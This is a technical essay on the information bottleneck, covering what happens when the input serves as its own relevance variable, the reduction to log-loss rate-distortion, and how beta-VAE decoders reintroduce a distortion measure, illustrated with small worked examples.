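# The information bottleneck when the input is its own relevance variable: compression, distortion measures and the line between structure and noise

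## Two ways to say what a compressed description should keep

The information bottleneck is a method for compressing a signal while keeping the information it carries about something else. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* with cases like speech in mind. A recording holds far more than the words, but someone building a speech recogniser wants only the words. Rate-distortion theory, the older approach to lossy compression, needs a distortion measure, a rule that scores how bad each possible error is. The bottleneck instead needs a second variable, such as a transcript.

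Often the signal is the only variable, and the obvious choice is to use it as both the input and the relevance variable. The question is then whether any principle still separates the structure a description should keep from the noise it may drop, or whether the choice of error measure decides everything. Answering it requires describing both methods in some detail, and one small example is enough to show how they differ.

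### Bits, encoders and decoders

Suppose a source X emits one of four numbers, −2, −1, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4. Its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is 2 bits, so a listener needs two yes-or-no answers to learn which number it emitted. An encoder p(t|x) maps each input x to a representation t, possibly with some randomness. A decoder q(x|t) gives a distribution over inputs for each t.

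Let T record only the sign. On receiving "plus", the decoder puts half its probability on 1 and half on 2, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. That remainder is the conditional entropy H(X|T), and the mutual information is the reduction that T achieved:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

This is the rate, the amount of information the representation carries about the input. If T instead records only the magnitude, 1 or 2, the rate is again 1 bit. The rate gives no reason to prefer one encoder to the other, and an encoder that records nothing has a lower rate than both. Choosing an encoder therefore requires a further criterion for which details matter.

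### Keeping what a distortion measure rewards

In rate-distortion theory that requirement is a function d(x,t), the cost of describing x by t. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate that holds the average cost to D:

R(D) = min I(X;T) over all encoders with average d(x,t) ≤ D.

*Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) works out R(D) for a coin, with distortion measured as the fraction of tosses reproduced wrongly. For a fair coin, R(D) is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D, so allowing 10 percent errors reduces the required rate to about 0.53 bits per toss. For a source with independent symbols and bounded distortion, codes that compress long blocks of symbols together can get arbitrarily close to R(D), and no code can use fewer bits per symbol at the same distortion.

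R(D) never rises as D grows, and it is convex. To trace the curve, one turns the constraint into a price and minimises

I(X;T) + β · (average of d(x,t)).

Here β says how much rate one would pay to remove a unit of distortion, and the slope of the curve at the solution is −β. Differentiating with respect to each p(t|x), while keeping the probabilities for each x summing to one, leaves log [p(t|x)/p(t)] equal to −β d(x,t) plus a term that depends on x alone. Hence the optimal encoder:

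p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β d(x,t)) / Z(x,β),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. (With natural logarithms, that is; counting in bits only rescales β.) The encoder starts from how often it uses t overall and discounts t exponentially by its cost for this particular x.

Suppose the four-number example uses squared error as its distortion measure and allows two reproduced values, −1.5 and 1.5. At β = 0.5, the encoder maps 1 to the wrong value about 5 percent of the time and 2 only about 0.25 percent of the time, because the error is larger for 2. As β increases, the encoder approaches the sign rule. The formula for the encoder contains p(t), which itself depends on the encoder, so it does not give the encoder directly. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm alternates between computing p(t) from the encoder and the encoder from p(t) until the two agree.

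All of this takes d as given, without saying where it should come from. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, but it still needed a criterion for a good copy. A continuous quantity takes infinitely many bits to specify exactly, so a continuous source has no finite rate until someone fixes a tolerance. Shannon showed that, under mild assumptions, any reasonable way of scoring a communication system amounts to averaging some function of the message sent and the message received, but he did not specify which function. His candidates included squared error, absolute error and, for speech and music, a measure based on the structure of the ear and brain, which "determine implicitly an evaluation". One version would count how often listeners mistake a word. Nobody could write down the function that the ear and brain determine,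 but Shannon thought that enough experiments could in principle determine it, and some of its properties were already known (the ear is fairly insensitive to phase, for example). He noted that even for discrete messages, counting wrong symbols is a tacit choice of criterion.

The same paper contains an early form of the exponential solution. Under the best encoding, given a reproduction, the probability of each source value falls off exponentially with its distance from that reproduction. Shannon thought such formal solutions "of little value" because they were so hard to evaluate in particular cases. When he returned to the subject in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959), he started from a table of distortions, with one entry for each pair of letters, and stated that the resulting rate function depends on that table as well as on the source.

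So the criterion comes from outside the theory, from whoever will use the copy. Engineers who know their application may be happy with that. For example, *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats the distortion measure as expressing what reconstruction quality means for the application.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek were less satisfied. The distortion function determines which features of the signal survive, and people often do not know those features in advance, so they argued that an arbitrary choice of distortion function is "an arbitrary feature selection". Speech was their main example. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude below that of the sound wave, so one could compress a recording enormously without losing a word, given a distortion function that penalized only lost words. But Tishby and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to write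 down the correct function, because what a listener picks out of the sound depends on the auditory system and on the speech that person heard early in life. Squared error is a convenient substitute, but it can be badly wrong. Cover and Thomas point out that a speech waveform and a copy shifted slightly in time are far apart in squared error, though a listener would find them very similar.

The four numbers give a small example of this. If T records the sign, the best guesses are ±1.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25. If T records the magnitude, the best guess is always 0, because plus and minus are equally likely, and the error is 2.5, the same as if T recorded nothing. With (|x| − |t|)² as the distortion measure, recording the magnitude would reduce the error and recording the sign would not, but nobody would choose that measure without having already decided that the magnitude mattered.

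### Keeping what bears on a second variable

The 1999 proposal was to leave d out and bring in a relevance variable Y, together with the joint distribution p(x,y) that ties it to the input. T depends on X alone, so whatever it reveals about Y it has to get through X. One then minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

over encoders. The first term is the rate, as before. The second rewards information about Y, with β setting how much. At β = 0 every input goes to the same point, and a larger β buys more detail about Y.

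A distortion measure appears anyway. Carrying out the same differentiation as before, Tishby and colleagues found that the optimal encoder has the old exponential form,

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β),

with one particular quantity where d used to stand. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[p‖q] = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], which measures how much one loses by predicting with the distribution q when the truth is p. It is cheap to describe x by t if knowing t leads to nearly the same predictions about Y as knowing x. How far apart two inputs lie as numbers or as waveforms plays no part.

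Averaged over inputs and representations, the divergence equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the information about Y that the encoder lost. The data fix I(X;Y), so keeping the average divergence low is equivalent to keeping I(T;Y) high. The bottleneck is therefore a rate-distortion problem with this divergence as its distortion measure. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) credits Harremoës and Tishby with making this link explicit.

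In ordinary rate-distortion theory, the distortion measure d stays fixed while the encoder changes. Here d depends on p(y|t), which changes with the encoder, so the algorithm needs a third step that recomputes p(y|t) on each round. Tishby and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges, but their proof does not show that the solution is unique.

To apply this to the four numbers, let Y be a reading of the input's magnitude that is correct 90 percent of the time. The inputs 1 and −1 then give the same prediction about Y, as do 2 and −2. Four simple encoders compare as follows.

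| What T records | Rate I(X;T), bits | Mean squared error | Information about Y, I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sign | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |

Keeping the sign gives a lower squared error, but keeping the magnitude preserves more information about the noisy magnitude. *On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains* (2026) contains a similar example, in which the four symbols form a Markov chain and occur with unequal frequencies. The optimal encoder there also treats 1 and −1 alike, and 2 and −2 alike.

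The last row of the table matters most for distinguishing structure from noise. Under squared error, the encoder records the sign first, but it will use a second bit for the magnitude if β is large enough. Under the bottleneck, it never records the sign, however large β is, because the sign adds a bit to the rate and reveals nothing about Y. Armstrong (2026) proved a general version of this in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*. If a summary of the input holds everything the input reveals about Y, as the magnitude does here, then averaging an encoder over all inputs that share the same summary preserves all its information about Y. The averaging also lowers the encoder's rate by exactly the information it carried about the input beyond the summary. For the encoder that records both sign and magnitude, the rate falls by one bit. The relevance variable therefore determines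 which part of the input is noise, and that part is noise at every setting of the trade-off.

The choice of Y still determines what counts as structure and what counts as noise, though. If Y is a faulty reading of the sign, the magnitude becomes noise. Tishby and colleagues acknowledged this: with the transcript as Y, the method keeps the words in a recording, and with the speaker's identity as Y, it keeps whatever distinguishes one voice from another. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses the category of a stimulus as Y, so neural activity should preserve information about the category and carry as little other information about the stimulus as possible. Someone still has to choose which features matter, but does so by choosing Y instead of a distortion function. *How many clusters?*, by Still and Bialek, describes the distortion function as an implicit distinction between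 relevant and irrelevant information, which the bottleneck makes explicit. That seems a fair description of the gain, because people can often name what a signal is for, and collect pairs of signals and transcripts, without being able to say how much every possible error in a waveform matters. The method does need enough of these pairs to estimate p(x,y), a problem the 1999 paper leaves to other work by assuming that the distribution is known.

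### Two letters for one trade-off

Notation in this literature is inconsistent. In the formulas above, β multiplies relevance, or distortion, and a large β means a detailed representation. Other writers put the weight on the rate. Still and Bialek maximise I(T;Y) minus a "temperature" times I(X;T), which is the bottleneck objective divided by −β, so their temperature is 1/β. The β-VAE, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, also has its weight on the rate, and its papers call that weight β. This report calls it λ instead, with λ = 1/β, so a large λ means a coarse representation. (The λ used by Shannon and by Cover and Thomas appears in the exponent with the distortion and corresponds to β.) *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) cautions that Y, too, has two meanings, denoting the relevance variable in the bottleneck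 and the reconstruction in rate-distortion theory. Below, Y always denotes the relevance variable.

### When the input is all there is

The most obvious reason to use X itself as Y is a lack of labels, since most recordings have no transcript and most photographs have no caption. Sometimes the data contain a natural substitute for labels. In *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023) compress the present state of a physical system and use its future state as Y. They compare this to MP3 compression, except that their method keeps what matters most for predicting the future rather than what matters most to the human ear. They tried it without labels on satellite films of the atmosphere and microscope videos of bacterial colonies. But the method needs data that unfold in time, so it doesn't work for a collection of unrelated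 photographs. It also takes prediction as the purpose of the description, which is again a choice of Y.

The other reason comes up in the study of neural networks. A researcher who wants to know what matters in a network's internal activations could take the network's output as Y. The description would then keep whatever bears on the output and discard the rest, including anything the network computed but did not use on the inputs in question. That is sensible for questions about the output, but someone who asks what structure the activations have in their own right has nothing like a transcript to use as Y. X then seems like the neutral choice because it rules out no feature in advance, but choosing it makes the objective trivial.

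## What the objective becomes when the input is its own relevance variable

Setting Y = X changes one term of the bottleneck objective. I(T;Y) becomes I(T;X), and because mutual information is symmetric, this is just the rate again:

I(X;T) − β I(T;X) = (1 − β) I(X;T).

The objective reduces to (1 − β)I(X;T), so every bit that T keeps about the input changes it by the same amount, 1 − β. Suppose X is discrete. If β is above 1, the factor 1 − β is negative, so minimizing the objective makes I(X;T) as large as possible, and T is a complete copy of the input. If β is below 1, the minimum is at I(X;T) = 0, where T is independent of the input. If β is exactly 1, the objective is zero for every encoder, so all encoders are equally good.

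Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019) state this result briefly in their survey, *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, and remark that neither copying the input nor ignoring it is desirable in a learned representation.

Part of this is true of every bottleneck problem. Since T depends on X alone, I(T;Y) never exceeds I(X;T), and for β up to 1 the best encoder keeps nothing whatever Y is. The difference lies above 1, where the amount kept normally grows smoothly with β. Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026), in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, give a formula for an input that is the relevance variable plus independent noise. In the Gaussian case, let ρ² be the share of the input's variance that comes from Y. The encoder keeps nothing until β reaches 1/ρ², and from there on the optimal rate is

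I(X;T) = ½ log₂ [ρ²(β − 1)/(1 − ρ²)] bits.

Park and colleagues keep the noise above zero, but we can let it shrink toward zero in their formula. With β fixed at 2, the rate is zero when half of the variance is noise, 1.6 bits when a tenth is noise, 3.3 bits at a hundredth and 5.0 bits at a thousandth. It grows without limit as X approaches Y. Over the same noise levels, the threshold 1/ρ² falls from 2 to 1.11, 1.01 and 1.001. In the limit, the rate jumps at β = 1 instead of rising gradually with β.

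The same conclusion follows from an older idea in statistics. A summary S of the input is called a sufficient statistic for Y if I(S;Y) = I(X;Y), as the magnitude was in the four-number example. X itself always qualifies, so sufficiency is a weak requirement. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei point out that copying the whole signal hardly counts as extracting anything from it. Lehmann and Scheffé therefore introduced the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. It has the lowest rate of any sufficient statistic, and the bottleneck approaches it as β grows.

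Now let Y be X. A statistic S is sufficient for X only if I(S;X) = H(X), so every sufficient statistic determines the input completely, and the minimal one is the input itself, up to a renaming of its values. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the bottleneck as a generalisation of the search for a minimal sufficient statistic, in which T has to keep only some of the information about Y. When Y = X, T has to keep a certain number of bits about the input, but it doesn't matter which ones.

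### Log loss and a straight line

The bottleneck has a distortion measure of its own, the divergence D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)], and it too simplifies. Once x is known, there is no doubt about y, so p(y|x) puts all its probability on y = x. One term of the sum survives:

D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] = 1 · log [1/p(x|t)] = −log p(x|t).

This is log loss, the surprise of the true input under the decoder's distribution. The loss is 1 bit if the decoder gave the true input a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave 1/8.

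Log loss is already part of the bottleneck objective for a general Y. Brekelmans and colleagues separate the divergence into a term that depends only on the data and a term that is the log loss of predicting Y from T. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, suggests that the original choice of mutual information rested on intuition about relevance, and that the connection with compression under log loss came later. On that later interpretation, which Park and colleagues also adopt, the bottleneck is a remote coding problem, in which the encoder has access to X but the score depends on how well the decoder predicts Y. When Y is X, the encoder has access to the variable being predicted, so the problem becomes ordinary lossy compression with log loss as the distortion measure.

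The rate-distortion function for this problem takes two lines to derive. For any encoder, the decoder that minimises average log loss is the true conditional distribution p(x|t), and the minimum is H(X|T). Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), holding the loss to D requires a rate of at least H(X) − D. Some encoder achieves this at every D, so

R(D) = H(X) − D, for D between 0 and H(X).

No and Weissman (2017), in *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression*, show that a simple code can be optimal for a long sequence of independent symbols. The encoder copies the first part exactly and sends nothing about the rest, and the decoder assigns the missing symbols the source's overall distribution. If the permitted loss is half of H(X), for example, the encoder sends the first half of the sequence and discards the second. Xu, Huang and You (2026), in *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion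 Functions*, prove the single-symbol version by revealing the symbol with some probability and otherwise sending an erasure mark.

The slope of R(D) at the solution is −β, so each β gives a different point on a curve such as the fair coin's. When R(D) is a straight line of slope −1, every point on the line is a solution at β = 1, and any other β gives one of its endpoints.

The formula for the optimal encoder degenerates in the same way. With log loss in the exponent it reads

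p(t|x) = p(t) p(x|t)^β / Z(x,β).

By Bayes' rule, p(t) p(x|t) equals p(x) p(t|x), so at β = 1 the right-hand side of the encoder equation is, after normalization, p(t|x) for any encoder. Every encoder therefore satisfies the equation that normally singles out a good one, and the iterative algorithm of Tishby and colleagues would return its random starting point.

### Why no β gives a partial description

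The input is an extreme case of a relevance variable Y that X determines completely, so that Y = f(X) for some function f. Other cases are common, such as the label of a photograph that belongs to exactly one category. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied all such cases by plotting the most information about Y that an encoder can keep at each rate I(X;T). The plot rises along the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. To show that encoders exist all along the slope, they constructed one that outputs Y with probability α and a constant otherwise. Moving α from 0 to 1 covers the whole slope.

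Every finite β above 1 selects the corner where the slope meets the flat part, and β = 1 ties all the points on the slope. (Kolchinsky and colleagues put the weight on the rate, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) This is acceptable for a classifier, because at the corner T keeps the label and discards everything else in the photograph, without any tuning of β. When f is the identity, though, H(Y) equals H(X), so the flat part vanishes and T at the corner is a complete copy of X.

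β plays its usual role when the plot bends, so that each further bit of rate adds less information about Y than the bit before. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for this, which is that every value of Y has nonzero probability under every input. Noise in the relation between X and Y therefore makes intermediate solutions possible, but the relation of X to itself has no noise. Even a little noise doesn't help much, because if Y is within ε of being a function of X, all the solutions lie within order −ε log ε of the corner.

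One repair is to fix the rate directly, and maximise I(T;Y) subject to I(X;T) ≤ r. Another, which Kolchinsky and colleagues propose because it is easier to optimise, is to penalise the square of the rate. (*Partial information decomposition* (2024) likewise recommends a squared or exponential penalty where the plot fails to bend.) With Y = X and a weight c on the squared rate, one maximises

I(X;T) − c I(X;T)²,

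which peaks at I(X;T) = 1/(2c), provided that the input has that much entropy. So c works as a dial where β did not. But the objective still depends on the encoder only through I(X;T), and all encoders with the chosen rate tie. The repair settles how many bits to keep and leaves open which ones.

Kolchinsky and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the digit's label as Y and a noisy layer of two units as T. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each of the ten digits, and a single cluster for everything. The squared penalty produced ten, six, three or one clusters, depending on the penalty's weight. In one run with three clusters, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same weight grouped the digits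 differently. This is expected because the score doesn't depend on how alike two digits look. The ten digits are about equally common, so each of the 45 ways of giving two of them their own clusters keeps about 0.92 bits about the label.

Even the clusters appeared because of the network's architecture. The encoder that copies the label or forgets it at random would have scored just as well, but the architecture could not implement it because T had to be a function of the image plus fixed noise. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding useful representations will generally require some measure of quality besides the bottleneck.

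They also conclude that if the last layer of a network determines Y without error, every earlier layer also holds all H(Y) bits about Y, so the layers can differ in how far they compress the input but not in how well they predict Y. In a network that reproduces a discrete input perfectly, the layers can't differ in compression either, because each must hold all H(X) bits.

### Two bits, one of them noise

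A source with four equally likely values shows what the tie means for structure and noise. Let X consist of two independent fair bits. One is a lasting signal, such as whether a switch is on, and the other is the result of a coin that someone flips again for every reading. The entropy of X is 2 bits, and anyone asked for a one-bit description would record the switch. The four encoders below all have a rate of 1 bit.

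| What T records | Rate, bits | Average log loss, bits | Information about the signal, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The coin bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the two bits agree | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both bits half the time, otherwise nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the loss is 0 when T reveals the bits and 2 when it does not, which averages to 1. The objective is 1 − β for all four encoders. Neither fixing the rate at 1 bit nor using the squared penalty distinguishes them. The last column distinguishes them, but computing it requires knowing which bit is the signal.

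Ruling out random encoders eliminates the half-the-time encoder but leaves the other three tied. No and Weissman also show that if the encoder must be deterministic and may use only M different messages, the lowest possible log loss is H(X) minus the largest entropy the message can have. The best encoder is therefore the one whose messages are most nearly equally frequent. Four equally likely inputs can be split into two equal groups in three ways: by the signal, by the coin, and by whether the two agree.

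With unequal frequencies, the rule does produce a preference, but it can be the wrong one. Suppose the switch is on 90 percent of the time. Its entropy is then only 0.47 bits, while the coin's is still 1 bit. Recording the switch leaves a log loss of 1 bit, and recording the coin leaves 0.47 bits. An encoder limited to two messages therefore minimises log loss by recording the coin and dropping the switch, although recording whether the two agree does equally well. Noise often makes up more of a signal's entropy than structure does, as in a grainy photograph, and each bit of noise recorded reduces log loss by one bit.

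In the example with fair bits, no formula that uses only p(x) can distinguish the signal from the coin. The four inputs are equally likely, so swapping the names "signal" and "coin" leaves the distribution unchanged. The difference is that the signal persists from one reading to the next while the coin is flipped afresh, which a single reading can't show. A second reading, with the same switch and a new flip, could serve as Y. The information about Y would then equal the last column of the table, and for β above 1 the signal-bit encoder would score better than the other three. Schmitt and colleagues similarly used the future of a physical system as the relevance variable.

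### Continuous inputs and the lack of any notion of nearness

If the input is continuous, specifying it exactly takes infinitely many bits, so I(X;X) is infinite. For β above 1, increasingly fine encoders drive (1 − β) I(X;T) towards minus infinity, so no encoder with a finite rate is optimal. At β = 1, the objective for an exact copy is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Adding noise to the representation, as in T = kX + N, keeps the rate finite for any given k, but increasing k makes the noise negligible and the rate grows without limit.

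Tishby and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming finite sets of values and advising that a continuous space first be quantised, or cut into bins. But the entropy of the binned input rises by about 1 bit each time the bin width halves, so someone has to choose a resolution. With Y = X and β above 1, the encoder will copy the bin number at whatever resolution they choose.

A related infinity appears when the bottleneck is applied to neural networks, even with ordinary labels as Y. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that for continuous inputs and several common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, the objective is infinite for almost every choice of weights in a deterministic network. This is because the representation holds infinitely many bits about the input but can hold only finitely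 many about the label. For discrete inputs, I(X;T) is finite but does not depend on the weights, according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), because a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of T. If Y = X as well, the objective is constant at every β, so training on it would change nothing. Kolchinsky and colleagues stress that the infinity is unrelated to their caveats.

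The divergence also fails to measure how good an approximation is. If t stands for a single point x′, the decoder puts all its probability on x′, and the divergence from any other point x is infinite, however close x is to x′. Describing a temperature of 20.0 degrees as 20.1 is therefore exactly as bad as describing it as 500. The decoder can avoid infinite loss only by spreading its probability over more points.

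If the reconstruction is a probability density, log loss is finite and the lowest rate is again a straight line in D. Xu and colleagues show that this rate is h(X) − D, where h(X) is the differential entropy, the counterpart of H(X) for densities. D has no lower limit, because a density can become ever more concentrated. They prove the result by dividing the range of X into M sets of equal probability, for any M, and encoding which set the input fell into. The proof does not require the sets to be intervals or the points in a set to be near one another.

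Two encoders each record one binary digit of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One records the first digit after the point, which shows which half of the range the number is in. The other records the twentieth, which leaves about half a million tiny intervals where the number could be, scattered over the whole range. Both have a rate of 1 bit and lower the log loss by 1 bit, but recording the first digit reduces the mean squared error from 1/12 to 1/48, while recording the twentieth reduces it by less than a trillionth.

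All these results hold because invertible relabelling does not change mutual information. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei list this among its basic properties, as I(X;T) = I(f(X);g(T)) for any invertible f and g. Suppose someone copies a collection of digital photographs and encrypts every file in the copy with the same key. Any encoder of the originals can be turned into an encoder of the encrypted files, with the same rate and log loss, by adding a decryption step at the start. Two photographs of the same face taken a moment apart look alike, but their encrypted versions may have nothing visible in common. Since the rate and log loss are the same for both collections, neither can depend on how alike the photographs look.

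The ordinary bottleneck is also invariant to renaming the inputs, but this does no harm because the distance between two inputs depends on what they predict about Y, which renaming does not change. When Y = X, each input predicts only itself, so all distinct inputs are equally far apart.

Restricting the decoder breaks the invariance. No and Weissman prove that for any distortion measure on a finite set of inputs, and a code with a fixed number of messages, there is a compression problem under log loss with the same optimal codes. In that problem, the excess loss of any worse code is proportional to its excess distortion in the original. Their construction allows the decoder to choose only from a fixed list of distributions, computed from the optimal solution under the original distortion measure. Log loss can therefore stand in for squared error or any other distortion measure, depending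 on the list.

Practical methods routinely restrict the decoder. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei observe that the variational autoencoder (the β-VAE with λ = 1) corresponds to Y = X and β = 1, where the bottleneck objective has the same value for every encoder. The autoencoder's own objective differs between encoders only because its designers fix a distribution for T in advance and take the encoder and decoder from parametrised families.

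## How a decoder brings a distortion measure back in

For a collection of photographs, nobody can compute I(X;T). The calculation needs p(t), the distribution of the representation averaged over all inputs, and p(x|t), the true distribution of inputs behind each representation. A β-VAE uses a model in place of each. Its decoder q(x|t), a neural network, replaces p(x|t), and a distribution m(t) of some simple form, usually a standard Gaussian, replaces p(t). Training minimises D + λR, where

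D = average of −log q(x|t),

R = average of log [p(t|x)/m(t)].

D is the decoder's log loss, and R is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution p(t|x) from m(t). With Y = X, the exact bottleneck objective is (1 − β) I(X;T), which takes the same value for all encoders with the same I(X;T). If a β-VAE's objective differs between two such encoders, it must be because D or R differs from the exact quantity it replaces.

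### Two bounds and the gaps in them

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that D and R bracket the mutual information:

H(X) − D ≤ I(X;T) ≤ R.

The lower bound holds because log loss is lowest, at H(X|T), when q(x|t) equals the true p(x|t). Any other decoder adds the average divergence between the two, the decoder gap G_q, so D = H(X) − I(X;T) + G_q. Similarly, R = I(X;T) + G_m, where G_m is the divergence of the true p(t) from the model m(t). Neither gap can be negative, so H(X) − D ≤ I(X;T) ≤ R.

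Substituting both expressions into the training objective, dividing by λ and writing β for 1/λ gives

(D + λR)/λ = βH(X) + (1 − β) I(X;T) + βG_q + G_m.

The first term depends only on the data and the second is the empty objective, so only the two gaps can differ between encoders of the same rate.

If q and m can take any form, both gaps vanish and the best attainable points lie on the same straight line as before, D = H(X) − R. Alemi and colleagues call its ends the auto-encoding limit, where T is a complete copy and D is zero, and the auto-decoding limit, where T is empty and D equals H(X). At λ = 1, every point on the line has the same objective value. Real models come from restricted families, so their best attainable points generally form a curve above the line. A β-VAE selects the point where this curve has slope −λ. According to Alemi and colleagues, the location of the point with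 slope −1 depends sensitively on the architecture and on the relative power of the encoder, the decoder and m(t).

The example of the switch and the coin shows how restricting the decoder bends the line. Suppose the two fair bits are displayed as three black-or-white pixels, two for the switch and one for the coin. The decoder must treat the pixels as independent given t, with a separate probability for each. Let m(t) be exact, so that R equals I(X;T). The last column gives the results when two pixels show the coin and one shows the switch.

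| What T records | Rate, bits | D, any decoder | D, pixelwise decoder, switch shown twice | D, pixelwise decoder, coin shown twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The coin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pixelwise decoder cannot represent the fact that two pixels always agree, so its loss counts their shared bit twice unless T records it. With the switch shown twice, the first bit of rate removes 2 bits of loss and the second removes 1. Any λ between 1 and 2 therefore keeps the switch and drops the coin, as one would want. But the same λ keeps the coin if the coin is shown twice, even though either set of three pixels can be converted into the other without losing information and both have an entropy of 2 bits.

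The restriction is reasonable. An object in a photograph usually covers many pixels, while sensor noise often affects each pixel separately, so a decoder that rewards whatever pixels share will often keep the object. But this separation of object from noise results from the choice to divide the input into pixels and predict each one separately.

Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *A Free-Energy Principle for Representation Learning*, derive the best encoder for a given decoder and a given m(t). Without the classification term that they also include, it is

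p(t|x) = m(t) q(x|t)^β / Z(x,β).

This is the exponential encoder of rate-distortion theory with −log q(x|t) as the distortion measure. For a given q and m, only one encoder satisfies this equation, whereas every encoder satisfied it at β = 1 when the decoder was the true p(x|t).

### What common decoders count as an error

A common decoder for images outputs a predicted value for each of the n numbers in the image, and assumes that the true values scatter around the predictions with a Gaussian distribution of fixed variance σ². If μ(t) is the list of predictions, the log loss is

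−ln q(x|t) = ‖x − μ(t)‖²/(2σ²) + (n/2) ln(2πσ²).

The second term is constant, so minimising log loss means minimising squared error. Conversely, Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) point out in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that anyone who trains on mean squared error alone has in effect assumed a Gaussian decoder with one particular variance.

For the source that emits −2, −1, 1 or 2, recording the sign therefore lowers a Gaussian decoder's loss and recording the magnitude does not, as with squared error. With variance 1, the loss is 1.04 nats for the sign and 2.17 nats for the magnitude, the same as for recording nothing. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the decoder instead always puts half its probability around t and half around −t, its loss is the same for x and −x, so recording the magnitude lowers the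 loss and recording the sign does not. Changing the decoder reverses which bit counts as structure, even though the source and the training objective stay the same.

For black-and-white images, the usual choice is a Bernoulli decoder, which outputs a probability pⱼ that pixel j is white. If xⱼ is 1 for white and 0 for black, the loss is the cross-entropy,

−Σⱼ [xⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)].

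Alemi and colleagues use a Bernoulli decoder as the simpler of their two decoders for handwritten digits. Its loss is a sum over pixels, so if it confidently predicts the right stroke one pixel too far to the left, it is penalized at every pixel where the predicted and actual strokes differ, even though the shape is correct.

Colour values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Rybkin and colleagues also consider a decoder that gives each of the 256 values its own probability. Like the unrestricted decoder discussed earlier, this decoder ignores how close two values of a pixel are to each other. Its only remaining restriction is that it treats each pixel separately. Other decoders use a smooth bell-shaped curve, cut into 256 steps, which gives nearby values similar probabilities and so makes closeness matter again.

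### Why λ acts as an assumed noise level

With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance C, the β-VAE minimises the average of ‖x − μ(t)‖²/(2C) plus λR, apart from the constant. Multiplying by 2C gives

average of ‖x − μ(t)‖² + 2λC · R.

λ and C appear only as a product. A β-VAE with λ = 4 and variance 1/2 therefore has the same solutions as one with λ = 2 and variance 1, or as an ordinary VAE (λ = 1) with variance 2. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, prove this in terms of gradients, which differ only by a constant factor that a change of learning rate can absorb. (Rybkin and colleagues give the equivalent variance as λ/2, which is right for a base variance of 1/2. For the base variance of 1 in their own formulas, it is λ.)

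The decoder's variance models how far observed inputs scatter around the signal they represent. Someone who tunes λ by looking at the reconstructions is therefore in effect choosing a noise level, which rises if they increase λ until the grain disappears and falls if they reduce λ to sharpen the picture. Rybkin and colleagues likewise describe tuning λ as setting the decoder's variance by hand. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) connects the noise level to cases in which some coordinates of T carry no information about the input.

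The exchange also makes published likelihoods hard to compare. Suppose a network reconstructs colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with 12,288 values, with a mean squared error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reconstruction loss per image is about 7,200 nats if the assumed variance is 1/2, and about −10,900 nats if it is 0.01. (The loss can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.) Kim and Lee report that models whose output looks equally good to people often have log-likelihoods anywhere from minus a million to plus a million.

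The obvious remedy is to learn the variance from the data. The term (n/2) ln(2πσ²) is then no longer constant, and it prevents the network from excusing large errors by declaring a huge variance. For a single variance shared by all pixels and images, Rybkin and colleagues show that the best value is simply the mean squared error. Putting that value back into the loss gives

D = (n/2) ln(2πe · mean squared error).

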